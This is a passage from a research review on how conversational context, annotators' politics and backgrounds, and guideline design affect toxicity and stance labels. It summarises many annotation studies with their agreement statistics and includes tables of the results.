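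Two later studies found that context usually made comments look less toxic. Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli (2021), in *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?*, had crowd workers label 8,018 tweets with the earlier part of the thread. About three months later, workers from the same pool labelled the tweets without it. Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, had new annotators label 10,000 news comments with the parent comment shown. Other people had already labelled the same comments without it. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, calculated the share of toxic replies in these data with and without context.

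| Comments | Toxic without context | Toxic with context | Labels that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 from Wikipedia (Pavlopoulos and colleagues) | 4.4% | 6.4% | 5.2% |
| 8,018 tweets (Menini and colleagues) | 18% | 10% | 13% |
| 10,000 news comments (Xenos and colleagues; shares by Yue and Vance) | 7.2% | 1.2% | 5.3% |

The fall for news comments is slightly larger than the share of labels that changed, presumably because the two papers count toxic comments differently. It is also the hardest result to interpret, because the annotators who saw context came from another platform and may have been more lenient even without it. The Twitter study is better in this respect.

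The direction of the change probably depends on which kind of comment is common in the data. Many tweets contain swearing between friends, and a thread can make the friendly tone obvious. In the Twitter study, the correlation between profanity and the "abusive" label fell from 0.77 without context to 0.39 with it. Context can also make a polite comment look harmful, as when "Great argument!" is a reply to a comment that called somebody stupid.

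Menini and colleagues also report that workers who saw the context labeled fewer tweets abusive when the thread above was longer. Part of this difference was present even without context, when workers marked 14% of the tweets from the longest threads as abusive, compared with 20% of those with a single earlier tweet. Context still had a somewhat larger effect on the longest threads, reducing the number of abusive labels by a net 56%, compared with 42% for tweets with a single earlier tweet.

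In preliminary trials, Pavlopoulos and colleagues found that workers shown several earlier comments tended to ignore them all. The researchers switched to showing only the parent comment and asked whether it was more or less toxic than the reply, so that workers would have to read it. Yu and colleagues made annotators wait a few seconds after the parent appeared before they could open the reply.

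### Quoting a slur to condemn it

Philosophers distinguish using a word from mentioning it. A person who calls a neighbour a slur uses the word, while a person who repeats the slur to say that nobody should call the neighbour that mentions it. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, studied this distinction in replies that oppose hate or misinformation. People writing such replies often repeat the words they reject, as when someone traces the claim that Jews are born greedy to medieval stereotypes.

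The experiments tested AI models. GPT-4 mistook mention for use in 20% of the replies to hate speech, and in a separate test it labelled 9% of the replies as hate speech. That 9% fell below 2% when the researchers explained the difference between use and mention, gave examples and asked for step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so these rates are out of date.

It is less clear how often people make the same mistake. Gligorić and colleagues cite earlier work that found mislabelled mentions in existing datasets, and they suggest that dataset creators may not have considered such cases. They quote a typical annotation question: whether a text contains hateful or disrespectful language. A reply that quotes a slur to condemn it does contain such language, so an annotator can follow the instructions, answer "yes", and label the condemnation as abuse.

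As a rough human comparison, 19% of the Reddit replies that annotators labelled counter-hate when they saw the parent were labelled hate by annotators who didn't see it. Some of these replies insulted the other poster without quoting anything, such as "You're a sick person", so the figure doesn't measure how often annotators confuse use with mention. To separate the two, an annotator has to judge the author's stance toward the quoted words. This doesn't always require the parent, since the sentence about medieval stereotypes is clear by itself, but the annotator is still judging the author's stance toward a target, even when that target is inside the comment.

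### How relational is toxicity?

The low percentages of changed labels understate the effect of context on toxicity labels, because most comments are harmless regardless of context. In the Wikipedia sample, only 20 of the 250 comments were labeled toxic in either condition, and 13 of those 20 (65%) had different labels in the two conditions. In the Twitter data, the proportion was 64%.

Context didn't cause all of these changes. *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (Anuchitanukul, Ive and Specia, 2021) examined the 1,070 tweets whose label had changed. One of the researchers concluded that context was needed for 55% of them, that annotators had made a mistake in one condition or the other for 31%, and that 14% were unclear either way. This is one person's judgement, but it gives a reasonable estimate. About a third of the tweets labelled "abusive" in either condition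 got that label or not depending on whether annotators saw the thread.

Context affects the labels of some comments more than others. In *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025), an AI model wrote harmful and benign conversations around posts about eight social groups. The added context tended to make posts about Muslims, Black people and women look more toxic and posts about the other groups less toxic, while the overall share of toxic posts stayed at 40%. An average can therefore hide changes in both directions. Because the conversations were artificial, the study doesn't show how often this happens in real threads. In *ToxiREX* (2026), a more recent Reddit dataset, annotators see the comments much as they appeared on the site and can mark words in the surrounding context when they identify what a toxic comment implies.

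AI annotators may not benefit from context as people do. Yue and Vance found that Claude Haiku 5.5, a current AI model, flagged as toxic 12% of harmless news comments that didn't contain "you" or a related form, and 51% of those with four or more such words. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%. Replies deep in a thread address someone more often, so conversations appeared to grow more toxic under the model's labels but not under the human ones. Showing the model the parent comment made its false trend steeper.

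Whether a comment is toxic thus depends partly on what it replies to. Annotators can recognize an explicit threat without seeing the parent comment, but they often can't judge sarcasm, friendly swearing or quoted abuse without knowing what the author was answering or rejecting. It is hard to detect from annotator agreement that this information is missing. In the larger Wikipedia study, alpha was about 0.72 without the parent and 0.70 with it, although annotators who saw the parent found more than twice as many toxic comments.

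## Do annotators' politics and background change the stance they see?

Annotators' politics and background change stance labels, but the average effect is small. In a large dataset on global warming, Republicans and other annotators differed by one or two percentage points. In an experiment in two countries, ideology had almost no effect on the labels for clearly worded statements. The evidence on vague statements is mixed. Politics affects some toxicity labels more, although part of the difference may come from how researchers worded the task.

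### Opinions on global warming

In *Detecting Stance in Media on Global Warming*, Luo, Card and Jurafsky (2020) built the Global Warming Stance Dataset from 2,050 opinions in US news articles. Each opinion was a statement that an article attributed to someone, such as the words after "scientists say that". Crowd workers saw the opinion without its source and judged whether it agreed with, disagreed with or was neutral toward the target statement, "Climate change/global warming is a serious concern". The 398 workers mostly labelled 30 to 50 opinions each, and every opinion got eight labels.

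Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.54 to 0.64 over five rounds of labelling. Most mismatches were between neighbouring labels, such as "agree" and "neutral". One of the most divisive opinions among workers was "Global warming would open stretches of the Arctic Ocean to shipping and drilling", which an environmentalist could mean as a warning and an oil company could mean as good news.

Luo and colleagues expected people who doubt global warming to hear exaggeration in more of the opinions, and therefore to label more of them "agree". Simply counting each party's labels would not have been a fair test, because nobody labelled all the opinions and Republicans might have happened to get more alarming ones. The researchers instead used a hierarchical model, which estimates a score for each opinion and another for each annotator, and adds them:

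ηᵢⱼ = qᵢ + wⱼ

Here qᵢ is the position of opinion i on a scale from "disagree" to "agree", and wⱼ is how far annotator j leans toward one end of the scale regardless of the opinion. Two cut-off points divide the scale into the three labels. A higher total makes "agree" more likely but never certain.

The model is hierarchical because it also assumes that each annotator's lean varies around an average for people with the same characteristics:

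wⱼ ~ Normal(βXⱼ, σ²)

Xⱼ records annotator j's party, gender and so on, β is the effect of those characteristics, and σ is how much annotators with the same characteristics still differ. If one Republican chooses "agree" unusually often, the model can treat this as one person's habit instead of 40 separate pieces of evidence about Republicans.

Republicans were about 1.05 times as likely as other annotators to answer "agree", and women about 1.04 times as likely. Democrats were slightly less likely to do so, but the difference shrank from a factor of 0.96 to 0.98 when the model included the other characteristics. Age and education made little or no difference. The paper doesn't make clear whether 1.05 multiplies the probability or the odds, but the effect is small either way. About 38% of the final labels were "agree", and a factor of 1.05 would raise that to 39% or 40%.

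Ordinary disagreement was much larger. Even the more accurate group of annotators differed about 29% of the time from the labels the researchers inferred from everyone else's answers.

The model is limited because it gives each annotator the same lean on every opinion. If Republicans found alarming sentences more alarming than other people did, and reassuring sentences more reassuring, the two differences would cancel out and the model would show no party effect. A small average effect therefore doesn't rule out larger differences on particular sentences. The sample also included only about 85 Republicans, and 37% of the annotators were women.

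*Investigating Vaccine Buyer's Remorse* (2026) also found little sign that annotators' party affected the label closest to stance, which was regret about getting a COVID-19 vaccine. Democrats, Republicans and independents labelled social media comments for subject, vaccination status and regret. Party was clearly linked to their labels for subject (p < 0.001), but not to those for regret (p = 0.21) or vaccination status (p = 0.43).

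That test compares how often each group used a label, and two groups can use "regret" equally often for different comments, so the kappas are more informative here. For regret, kappa was 0.42 between Democrats and Republicans, 0.50 between Democrats and independents, and 0.37 between Republicans and independents. Republicans and independents agreed least, which suggests that political distance was not the main cause of disagreement.

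### Explicit and vague statements

*Whose truth is it anyway?* (Van der Velden, Loecherbach and colleagues, 2025) tested whether ideology matters more when a sentence leaves room for interpretation. About 2,000 people took part in the Netherlands in May 2022, and about 2,000 in the United States in January 2023. They read statements on four issues and answered whether the speaker was in favour, against or took no stance, or chose "don't know".

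The researchers randomly varied whether participants saw the party's name or just "X", and whether the statement was explicit or "underspecified", meaning that a reader would need outside information to work out the speaker's position. In the US version, "Republicans say immigration should be made more difficult" was explicit, and "Republicans say many immigrants are crossing our borders" was underspecified.

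The researchers calculated how far each participant's own position on a 0–10 left–right scale was from the position experts had given the party. They predicted that participants further from a party would be less likely to identify its position correctly, especially when the statement was vague.

Most participants gave the expected answer to explicit statements, so ideology could make little difference. In the main test, the coefficient for ideological distance in the Dutch data was 0.002 and barely significant. People further from the party were very slightly more accurate, which was unexpected. If the coefficient is measured per point on the scale, ten extra points of distance would raise the chance of a correct answer by only two percentage points. There was no meaningful effect in the US either.

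The results for vague statements depend on how answers are scored. Under strict scoring, the only correct answer is "no stance". The researchers later added a lenient scoring, which accepts either "in favour" or "against" for three of the four vague statements, because readers normally use context to work out what a speaker means. Only the Dutch experiment had a preregistration (an analysis plan recorded in advance), and it included only the strict scoring. The US experiment repeated the Dutch procedure with American parties and issues.

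With strict scoring, Dutch annotators' accuracy on vague statements rose from about 30% for people close to the party to about 40% for people far from it. With lenient scoring, American annotators' accuracy fell by about five points over the same range. The two scorings reward nearly opposite answers, so both results could mean that people far from a party were somewhat more likely to answer "no stance". Van der Velden and colleagues had instead expected them to read more into vague statements.

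Other results don't fit that explanation so well. With lenient scoring, over-reading (finding a stance where the sentence doesn't state one) rose with ideological distance in the Netherlands and fell in the US. The paper also describes the Dutch rise in accuracy as matching the hypothesis, although the hypothesis was that distance would reduce accuracy. It is therefore still unclear whether ideology affects how people read vague statements.

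The paper focuses more on political knowledge. According to its introduction, better-informed people were more likely to infer a position from a vague sentence, but its test did not support this hypothesis overall. People with more political knowledge tended to be more accurate in the Netherlands but less accurate in the US.

Even if knowledge has this effect, the effect isn't necessarily a bias. Someone who reads "Democrats say carbon emissions policy should be implemented differently" and knows the party's record can make a good guess about which way it wants to change the policy. A label based on a correct guess is an error only if it is meant to describe the sentence alone.

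### Hiding the party's name

Annotators can form expectations from a party's name before they read the sentence. Van der Velden and colleagues cite a 2018 study of Austrian party texts by Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer, which found that coders relied on party names. Given the same sentence, coders were more likely to mark a left-wing party as favouring immigration and a right-wing populist party as opposing it.

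The planned tests gave little support to hiding the name as a remedy. Hiding the name did not reduce the effect of ideology in either country, though ideology had hardly any effect to begin with. It also did not reduce the effect of political knowledge under strict scoring, but under lenient scoring there was some evidence that it did in the Netherlands.

An exploratory comparison was more encouraging. For vague statements, hiding the party reduced over-reading from 85% to 80%. Vagueness lowered accuracy by 30 percentage points when the party was hidden and by 45 when it was named. This comparison was unplanned, so a new experiment is needed to confirm the results.

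Since 80% of people still found a stance in a vague statement by "X", the party's name can't be the main cause of over-reading. Part of the cause may be an unclear target. Most of the vague statements called for a change to something, such as the tax system, and participants mostly labelled them "against". That label makes sense if the target is the current tax system, but it counts as a mistake under strict scoring because the statement doesn't specify what the new system should be.

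Hiding the name may not work for every topic. It increased over-reading in the exploratory results for immigration, although the paper also reports that the vague immigration sentence with a hidden party was the only one that people tended to read as neutral. Hiding the name also removes evidence that annotators need when asked to label what the speaker believes.

### Toxicity labels

Politics has a clearer effect on some toxicity labels, and the direction of the effect depends on the text. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 US crowd workers rate how offensive and how racist they found 15 posts. Five posts expressed anti-Black views, five were in African American English and five contained swearing. The table shows how workers' conservatism correlated with their average rating for each kind of post.

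| Posts | Offensiveness rating | Racism rating |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-Black | −0.37 | −0.44 |
| African American English | Not significant | 0.08 (borderline) |
| Swearing | 0.17 | Not significant |

Conservatives rated the anti-Black posts as less offensive than liberals did, but the swearing as more offensive. A dataset that mixed all three kinds of post could therefore show almost no average effect of politics, even if politics strongly affected ratings of one kind. Specific beliefs predicted ratings better than general ideology did. Scores on a scale of racist beliefs correlated at −0.57 with racism ratings for the anti-Black posts.

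These correlations probably overstate the effect on a single label, because averaging five ratings removes much of the random variation. Sap and colleagues also ran a study closer to ordinary annotation, in which 173 workers labelled 571 posts, with six ratings per post. Racist beliefs were still significantly linked to lower ratings for anti-Black posts, but conservatism was not. Conservatives did rate posts in African American English as somewhat more offensive and racist.

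Whether annotators belong to the group a post targets can also affect how toxic they find it, but the direction varies by group. Suvarna and colleagues found that outsiders rated content about Asian people as less toxic than Asian annotators did, but rated content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did.

Many effects of background weaken when researchers allow for differences between individual annotators and between texts, as Luo and colleagues did. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, reanalysed four English datasets of harmful language this way. In two of them, one on offensiveness and one on hate speech, no annotator characteristic had a reliable effect on its own. The original analysis of the offensiveness data had found demographic effects, but the reanalysis suggests that these may have appeared because the original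 did not give each annotator a separate baseline. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) similarly found no significant effect of gender in a model that separated annotators from tweets, and found that most of the variation came from the tweets.

The reanalysis did find effects that depended on a combination of annotator characteristics, or on both the annotator and the text. In the hate speech data, older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger conservatives, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger liberals. In the offensiveness data, hateful words influenced older annotators more. But the method is designed to shrink small, uncertain effects toward zero, so it could easily miss an effect as small as the party difference on global warming.

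In a third dataset, opinions about the particular comment, such as whether a site should remove it, were the only annotator characteristics with a consistent independent effect. Maurer and colleagues take this as a reason to collect such opinions. But an annotator who thinks a site should remove a comment has more or less already called it toxic, so the finding does little to explain why people disagree.

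We can't conclude from these studies that politics affects toxicity labels more than stance labels by any definite amount. A correlation of −0.44 and a ratio of 1.05 are on different scales, and Sap and colleagues selected posts about race because they expected people to disagree about them. They also asked for personal opinions and gave no fixed definition of toxicity, while Luo and colleagues explained each stance label and had workers practise on six examples.

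Instructions could account for much of the gap, because asking people for their own reaction lets their politics influence the answer. For example, in *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (Sirotkina, 2026), 5,575 US adults gave about 82,000 ratings of political images. How favourably they rated an image depended on their party and social identity, and which identity mattered varied from image to image. However, they were evaluating the images, and a Democrat and a Republican can feel very differently about a campaign poster while agreeing on which candidate it supports.

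### Posts about the 2024 election

In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026), crowd workers labelled 1,000 posts about the 2024 US election, with three workers per post. They marked each post for five categories, which could overlap, so several labels from the same people can be compared. The researchers measured the link between ideology and each label with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association).

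| Label | Link to ideology (V) | Average kappa between workers |
|---|---|---|
| Speculation | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Hate speech | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| Conspiracy | 0.06 | 0.43 |

Of the three labels, "speculation", which the study defines as bold assertions without credible evidence, had the strongest link to annotators' ideology. Judging speculation is similar to judging stance in that annotators have to compare the post with their own beliefs about the world, and people who trust different news sources may reach different conclusions. But "conspiracy" seems to depend on such beliefs just as much, and it had the weakest link to ideology.

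Centrists used the "speculation" label most, so its use also didn't rise or fall steadily from left to right, and its correlation with conservatism was only about −0.07. Conservatives used "hate speech" somewhat more often than liberals.

The study had only 34 workers, of whom three were Republicans and one was very conservative. Its significance tests treat roughly 3,000 labels as independent, although each worker supplied about 88 of them. If one Republican applies "hate speech" very freely, that person's habit can show up in the tests as a difference between parties.

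The 33 workers who stated their ideology fell into five groups. Even if ideology had no effect, randomly dividing 33 people into five groups would appear to explain roughly 4/32, or an eighth, of the variation between them. If differences between workers account for a quarter of all the variation in a label, ideology would appear to explain about 3% of it by chance, which corresponds to a V of about 0.18. The result for "hate speech" could therefore easily be chance. The 0.27 for "speculation" is harder to dismiss, but a study with more conservatives would have to confirm it.

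### Why group averages say little about individuals

Even a real difference between groups may barely help predict one person's label. Suppose a Republican and a non-Republican label the same opinion on global warming, and only one of them answers "agree". If the difference is as small as Luo and colleagues estimated, the chance that the Republican gave that answer is only 51% or 52%.

The political effect on anti-Black posts was much larger, but an annotator's politics still left a lot of uncertainty about their ratings. The correlation was −0.44. If both measures roughly follow a bell curve, the more conservative of two annotators would give the lower average racism rating about 65% of the time. The percentage would probably be lower for a single post.

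The ecological fallacy is inferring an individual's behaviour from a group average. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) used data from 5,002 annotators to test how much group membership helps a program predict individual toxicity labels. One version learned each annotator's habits from that person's earlier labels. Another also learned patterns shared by people of the same gender, age, education or sexual orientation. For a third version, the researchers shuffled annotators between groups, so that the "women", for example, were a random mix.

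The real groups did not significantly improve the predictions. For female annotators, the average F1 score was 62.3 with real gender groups, 62.4 with shuffled ones and 62.2 with no groups. Gender may still have an effect, because the program already had each person's earlier labels and might have picked up any gender difference from them.

In a later study, *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by testing a language model on annotators who were not in its training data. They trained the model on 147,297 labels from 2,614 annotators across five tasks, including offensiveness, politeness and sentiment. They gave the model either the text alone, the text with the annotator's age, gender, race and education, or the text with the annotator's ID number.

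For annotators who also appeared in the training data, demographic details improved the predictions a little and the annotator's ID number improved them much more. For new annotators, demographic details added almost nothing. The small improvement came mainly from annotators whose combination of details was unique in the test data. If only one annotator was a Hispanic woman aged 40 to 44 with a college degree, the model could identify her from those details and learn how she tended to label. Predictions improved little for annotators who shared their details with many others.

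Neither study included political affiliation, which might predict labels on political topics better than age or education does. Vitsakis, Parekh and Konstas (2024), in *Voices in a Crowd*, come closer to testing this. They trained programs, without demographic information, to predict individual labels in the Global Warming Stance Dataset and in a dataset of news sentences marked as politically biased or not. They then sorted the predicted behaviour into clusters and checked whether annotators in the same cluster had similar politics.

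For the best-performing combination of methods on the news data, 7 of the 19 clusters (about 37%) had a political make-up clearly different from that of the whole dataset. Most clusters were politically mixed, so people with different politics often labelled sentences in similar ways. But the programs' imperfect predictions may have blurred some real political differences.

Even large, apparently representative groups of annotators may give different results. Maurer and colleagues randomly split the 4,309 annotators of a toxicity dataset into two equal groups with similar backgrounds. Both groups had labelled the same texts under the same guidelines, but only about half of the effects the researchers found appeared in both. A handful of annotators from each party is much weaker evidence of how Democrats or Republicans read a text.

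## How much can guidelines and task design improve agreement?

Guidelines improve agreement most when annotators start with different ideas of what a label means. In *Hate Towards the Political Opponent*, Lara Grimminger and Roman Klinger saw this with hate labels but not with stance labels. Two students labelled the same tweets about the 2020 US election for hateful or offensive language and for stance toward each candidate, in three rounds of 100 tweets. After each round, they discussed their disagreements and added to the guidelines. A third student and one of the first two then used the finished guidelines to label another 100 tweets.

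| Round | Annotators | Hate | Stance toward Trump | Stance toward Biden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First pair | −0.02 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| 2 | First pair | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 3 | First pair | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| 4 | One of the pair and a newcomer | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.76 |

The first revision described hateful language in more detail, added examples and specified that name-calling, such as "Dementia Joe", counts as hateful. The second added abbreviated insults that the annotators had missed and refined the definition of a neutral mention. Kappa for hate rose after each revision. Kappa for stance was already about 0.8 in the first round, and the revisions changed it little. Part of that agreement was easy to reach because about a third of the tweets didn't mention Trump, and annotators only had to notice that.

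Each round had only 100 tweets, so small changes in kappa may be due to chance. If 12% of the tweets in each round were hateful, as in the final dataset, the four kappas for hate correspond to about 21, 12, 6 and 8 mismatches. The improvement over the first three rounds is too large to be due to chance, but the drop in agreement in the fourth round reflects only about two more mismatches. By the same kind of estimate, mismatches about Trump doubled from 14 to 28 when the newcomer joined, which is harder to attribute to chance.

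With only three annotators, it's impossible to tell whether the newcomer read tweets in an unusual way or the first two had come to share unwritten assumptions. Similarly, in *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a new annotator found stigma in 67% of items, while two experienced annotators found it in 30% and 25%. A fair test of guidelines therefore needs several people who had no part in writing them. In the election study, one of the original two students also labelled the whole dataset alone, so that student's habits affect every label in it.

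### Naming the target

An annotator given the target "Bitcoin" might judge whether a tweet's author likes the currency, but one given "Bitcoin is legal in Malaysia" has to judge whether the author thinks that statement is true. *Stanceosaurus* (Zheng, Baheti and colleagues, 2022) used full sentences like the second as targets for 28,033 tweets about false or doubtful claims. RumourEval instead uses the first tweet in a thread as the claim. With five labels, kappa in *Stanceosaurus* was 0.62 for English, 0.67 for Hindi and 0.77 for Arabic. Nobody labelled the same tweets with vaguer targets, so these figures don't show how much the full sentences helped.

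Researchers can also mark the target inside the text. *StutterStigma-TR* (2026), a dataset of Turkish posts about stuttering, marked the expression that annotators had to interpret, and four annotators reached a kappa of 0.66. By contrast, *Design Choices for Crowdsourcing Implicit Discourse Relations* (2023) asked crowd workers to label how two consecutive sentences were connected, but didn't require them to consider both sentences in full. Some workers labelled a relation that held between only parts of the sentences.

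The best experimental evidence comes from research on media bias. In *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned definitions to 354 people, who each rated six news articles for four kinds of bias on a scale from 1 to 6. For "linguistic bias", the average rating was 3.77 when the definition concerned word choice and 2.97 when it concerned demeaning labels. Making a definition longer, without changing what it was about, clearly changed the ratings for only one of the four kinds.

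Longer definitions also did little to improve agreement. Alpha was 0.40 with long definitions and 0.35 with short ones, a difference small enough that it could be sampling error. A team with limited time for its guidelines would probably do better to decide exactly what annotators are judging than to write longer definitions.

### Strict and lenient rules for implied stance

A strict rule counts a reply as taking a side only if it says so, while a lenient rule also lets annotators infer a side from hints. Zheng and colleagues reserved "supporting" for tweets that explicitly affirmed the claim or gave evidence for it, but also had annotators record whether a tweet that merely discussed the claim leaned one way, so their labels can be counted under either rule. Under the strict rule, 12% of the English tweets supported their claim. Counting tweets that leaned toward support raises the share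 to 33%.

The lenient rule did not clearly reduce agreement. When the researchers counted leanings and merged everything else into one class, kappa rose to 0.67 for English and 0.74 for Hindi, but fell to 0.73 for Arabic. Merging the classes probably raised agreement, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the lenient rule. Still, the rule evidently affects how many endorsements researchers find much more than how well annotators agree.

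Sakketou, Lahnala and colleagues (2022) collected 3,526 Reddit posts on topics such as abortion and gun control for *Investigating User Radicalization*. Annotators marked 91% of the stances they found as implied, so a strict rule that counted only explicit stances would have excluded most of them. The guidelines allowed annotators to infer a stance from, for example, support for somebody who held it. They were supposed to open earlier posts in the thread only if they couldn't infer the stance without them, and did so for 58% of their labels. This saves time, but it lets two annotators judge the same post from different evidence.

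Another option is to collect both readings. *Surfacing the Unsaid* uses one label for the feeling the words express and another for the feeling they imply in context. A polite "thank you" that hides irritation is positive on the first and negative on the second. The two labels combine into nine classes, on which three experts reached an alpha of 0.52. That agreement is only moderate, but the separate labels let researchers see whether annotators disagreed about the expressed feeling or the implied one.

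Stricter criteria don't reliably raise agreement. Thorn Jakobsen, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *The Sensitivity of Annotator Bias to Task Definitions in Argument Mining*, had 1,013 Americans label 600 sentences under four definitions of an argument. The loosest counted any opinionated claim as an argument, and the strictest required evidence. Agreement between men and women, and between liberals and conservatives, was low under all four definitions and did not consistently rise or fall as they got stricter. Under the loosest definition, liberals and conservatives labeled similar shares of the sentences as arguments but often disagreed about which ones.

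### Splitting the neutral class

Sakketou and colleagues started with separate labels for "neutral" and "stance not inferrable". Annotators confused the two in the first trial, so the researchers kept only "not inferrable". They then asked annotators to give a reason for choosing it: the post was irrelevant, asked a question without revealing a stance, was impossible to understand, or was on topic but gave no clue to the stance.

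Splitting can also produce classes too rare to be useful. Grimminger and Klinger had a "mixed" label for tweets with both positive and negative remarks about a candidate. Of the final 3,000 tweets, 20 had this label for Trump and 47 for Biden. A round of 100 tweets would contain one or two of these, too few to measure whether annotators agree on them.

Merging neutral, unclear and mixed labels into one class still leaves annotators to decide where that class ends and support or opposition begins. For *Beyond Polarization* (2026), four graduate students labelled 40 statements as "support", "oppose" or a combined class of this kind. Kappa was 0.40, and all four students agreed on only 15 statements. Alpha was higher, at 0.56, when it counted "support" versus "oppose" as a worse mismatch than either one versus the combined class, which suggests that most disagreements involved the combined class.

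*EMBRACE* (2025), which labels users' stance toward an AI assistant's proposals, makes a more promising split by giving replies that start a new topic their own label. A change of topic is usually easy to recognize, and labeling it neutral would be misleading. Kappa for stance was still only about 0.5 in two of its sets of conversations.

The safest design is probably to ask annotators first which side the reply takes and then, if it takes none, why. Researchers can merge the reasons later, but splitting a single "neutral" label would require annotators to look at the replies again.

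### Training and selecting annotators

Annotators' expertise can affect agreement considerably. In the study from which Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues took one of their four definitions, kappa was 0.72 for two experts and about 0.4 for two non-experts. Because experts are expensive, Sakketou and colleagues looked for crowd workers who labelled the way experts did.

The researchers first used a demanding qualification test and accepted work only from people who did well on posts where at least two of three experts had agreed. The workers still agreed poorly with one another. The researchers then obtained expert labels for about 650 posts, measured how closely each worker matched them, and kept the best performers for the rest of the data. The selected workers agreed with one another more than the first group had, but less than the experts did. Their majority votes matched the experts' labels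 well, especially on whether a post was for or against.

That last result is probably too favourable. Experts labelled only 673 posts in total, so the researchers must have checked the selected workers largely on the same posts used to select them. Some workers will have scored well partly by luck and would do somewhat worse on new posts. A second set of expert labels, not used for selection, would have given a fairer estimate.

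Teaching annotators about the topic may help more than training them to use the labels. The selected workers agreed less about Brexit, nuclear energy and capitalism than about abortion and veganism, which the researchers attribute to technical terms and unfamiliar politics. Zheng and colleagues asked their annotators to read about each claim before labelling tweets on it. But long training does not guarantee agreement, as DEBAGREEMENT's well-trained annotators still disagreed on most pairs.

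### Confidence ratings and second choices

Another approach is to let annotators say they are unsure. For *SCRum-9*, a set of 7,516 replies to rumour tweets in nine languages, annotators had a 40-minute training session and labelled 60 English test items. The researchers kept the annotators whose labels were close to their own. Each annotator then chose a stance for every reply and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Anyone whose rating was 3 or lower also had to choose a second label or say they were too uncertain to choose one.

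The table gives the average agreement between pairs of annotators, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Language | First choice only | With confidence and second choice |
|---|---|---|
| Czech | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| German | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| English | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Spanish | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| French | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Hindi | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Polish | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Portuguese | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Russian | 0.48 | 0.59 |
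| All | 0.49 | 0.60 |

The measure is cosine similarity, which treats each annotator's answer as a list of weights, one for each label, and compares the lists. The first column uses only first choices, so a pair of annotators scores 1 for the same label and 0 for different ones, and the result is raw agreement, uncorrected for chance. The second column includes second choices, so a pair gets partial credit if, for example, one annotator chose "comment" with "rejecting" as a second choice and the other chose "rejecting".

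The first column makes the annotators look worse than they were. Two people labelled each reply, and a third labelled only the replies the first two disagreed on, so the hardest replies seem to count several times in the average. The total of 18,280 labels implies that the first two annotators agreed on roughly 60% of replies.

The gain in the second column also needs careful interpretation, because even random second choices would sometimes match. Suppose two annotators agree on half of the replies, and each always gives a weight of 0.6 to the first choice and 0.4 to another label picked at random. Their score would rise from 0.50 to about 0.59. In *SCRum-9*, only 26% of labels came with a second choice, so this effect must have been much smaller. Most of the gain probably reflects real information, in that an annotator's second choice was often the label another annotator preferred.

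The confidence ratings preserve doubt that a single label would hide, though annotators did not change their minds or read the replies any better. Asking everyone for a rating also seems to work better than offering an optional box. Sakketou and colleagues let annotators tick a box if they were uncertain about a stance, and annotators ticked it for less than 3% of labels. In *SCRum-9*, annotators rated 64% of their labels below full confidence.

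### One reading or many

Before writing any rules, researchers have to decide whether they want annotators to apply a single reading or report their own. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls guidelines for the first approach prescriptive and guidelines for the second descriptive. A content moderation team needs prescriptive guidelines because it has to enforce one policy, while a researcher studying how readers differ in interpreting the same message needs descriptive ones.

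In an experiment comparing personal judgment with written criteria, 60 crowd workers were randomly divided into three groups, and each group labeled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. One group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" Another applied detailed written criteria and was told to ignore personal feelings. The third was asked whether the post met the criteria for hate speech, but got only a one-sentence definition.

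| Guidelines | Raw agreement | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive, with detailed criteria | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |

This is strong evidence that detailed criteria can raise agreement, because the researchers chose at random who received them. The prevalence effect doesn't explain the difference, because the balance of labels hardly changed. The figures imply that the more common label made up about 80% of the labels in the first and third groups and 83% in the second. The tweets were also difficult, as the researchers had picked only those on which earlier annotators had split two to one.

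The short definition did not improve agreement, which fits an earlier survey about posts on the European refugee crisis. In *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, Roß, Rist and colleagues (2016) found that people who read a definition of hate speech moved their opinions partly toward it but agreed with each other no better.

No comparable experiment exists for the stance of replies. The effect might well be smaller for stance, because "supports the message above" is a more familiar idea than "hateful", which people interpret in widely different ways. Detailed criteria should help most with questions that annotators would otherwise settle by habit, such as whether silence counts as consent.

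Both approaches have drawbacks. Prescriptive guidelines never cover every case, and whoever writes them decides whose reading becomes official. Descriptive labeling needs many more annotators, perhaps dozens per item, to represent a population. Low agreement is also harder to interpret under descriptive guidelines, since it can come from honest differences or from carelessness. Röttger and colleagues are most critical of datasets built without choosing either approach, because the labels are neither a consistent application of one rule nor a proper survey of opinion.

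### Agreement at the cost of validity

Strict rules can make annotators agree on labels that mean very little. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recount a UCLA study that sorted television programmes by how violent they were. The researchers worked hard to get high agreement and succeeded, but their categories put *America's Funniest Home Videos* at the same level of violence as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

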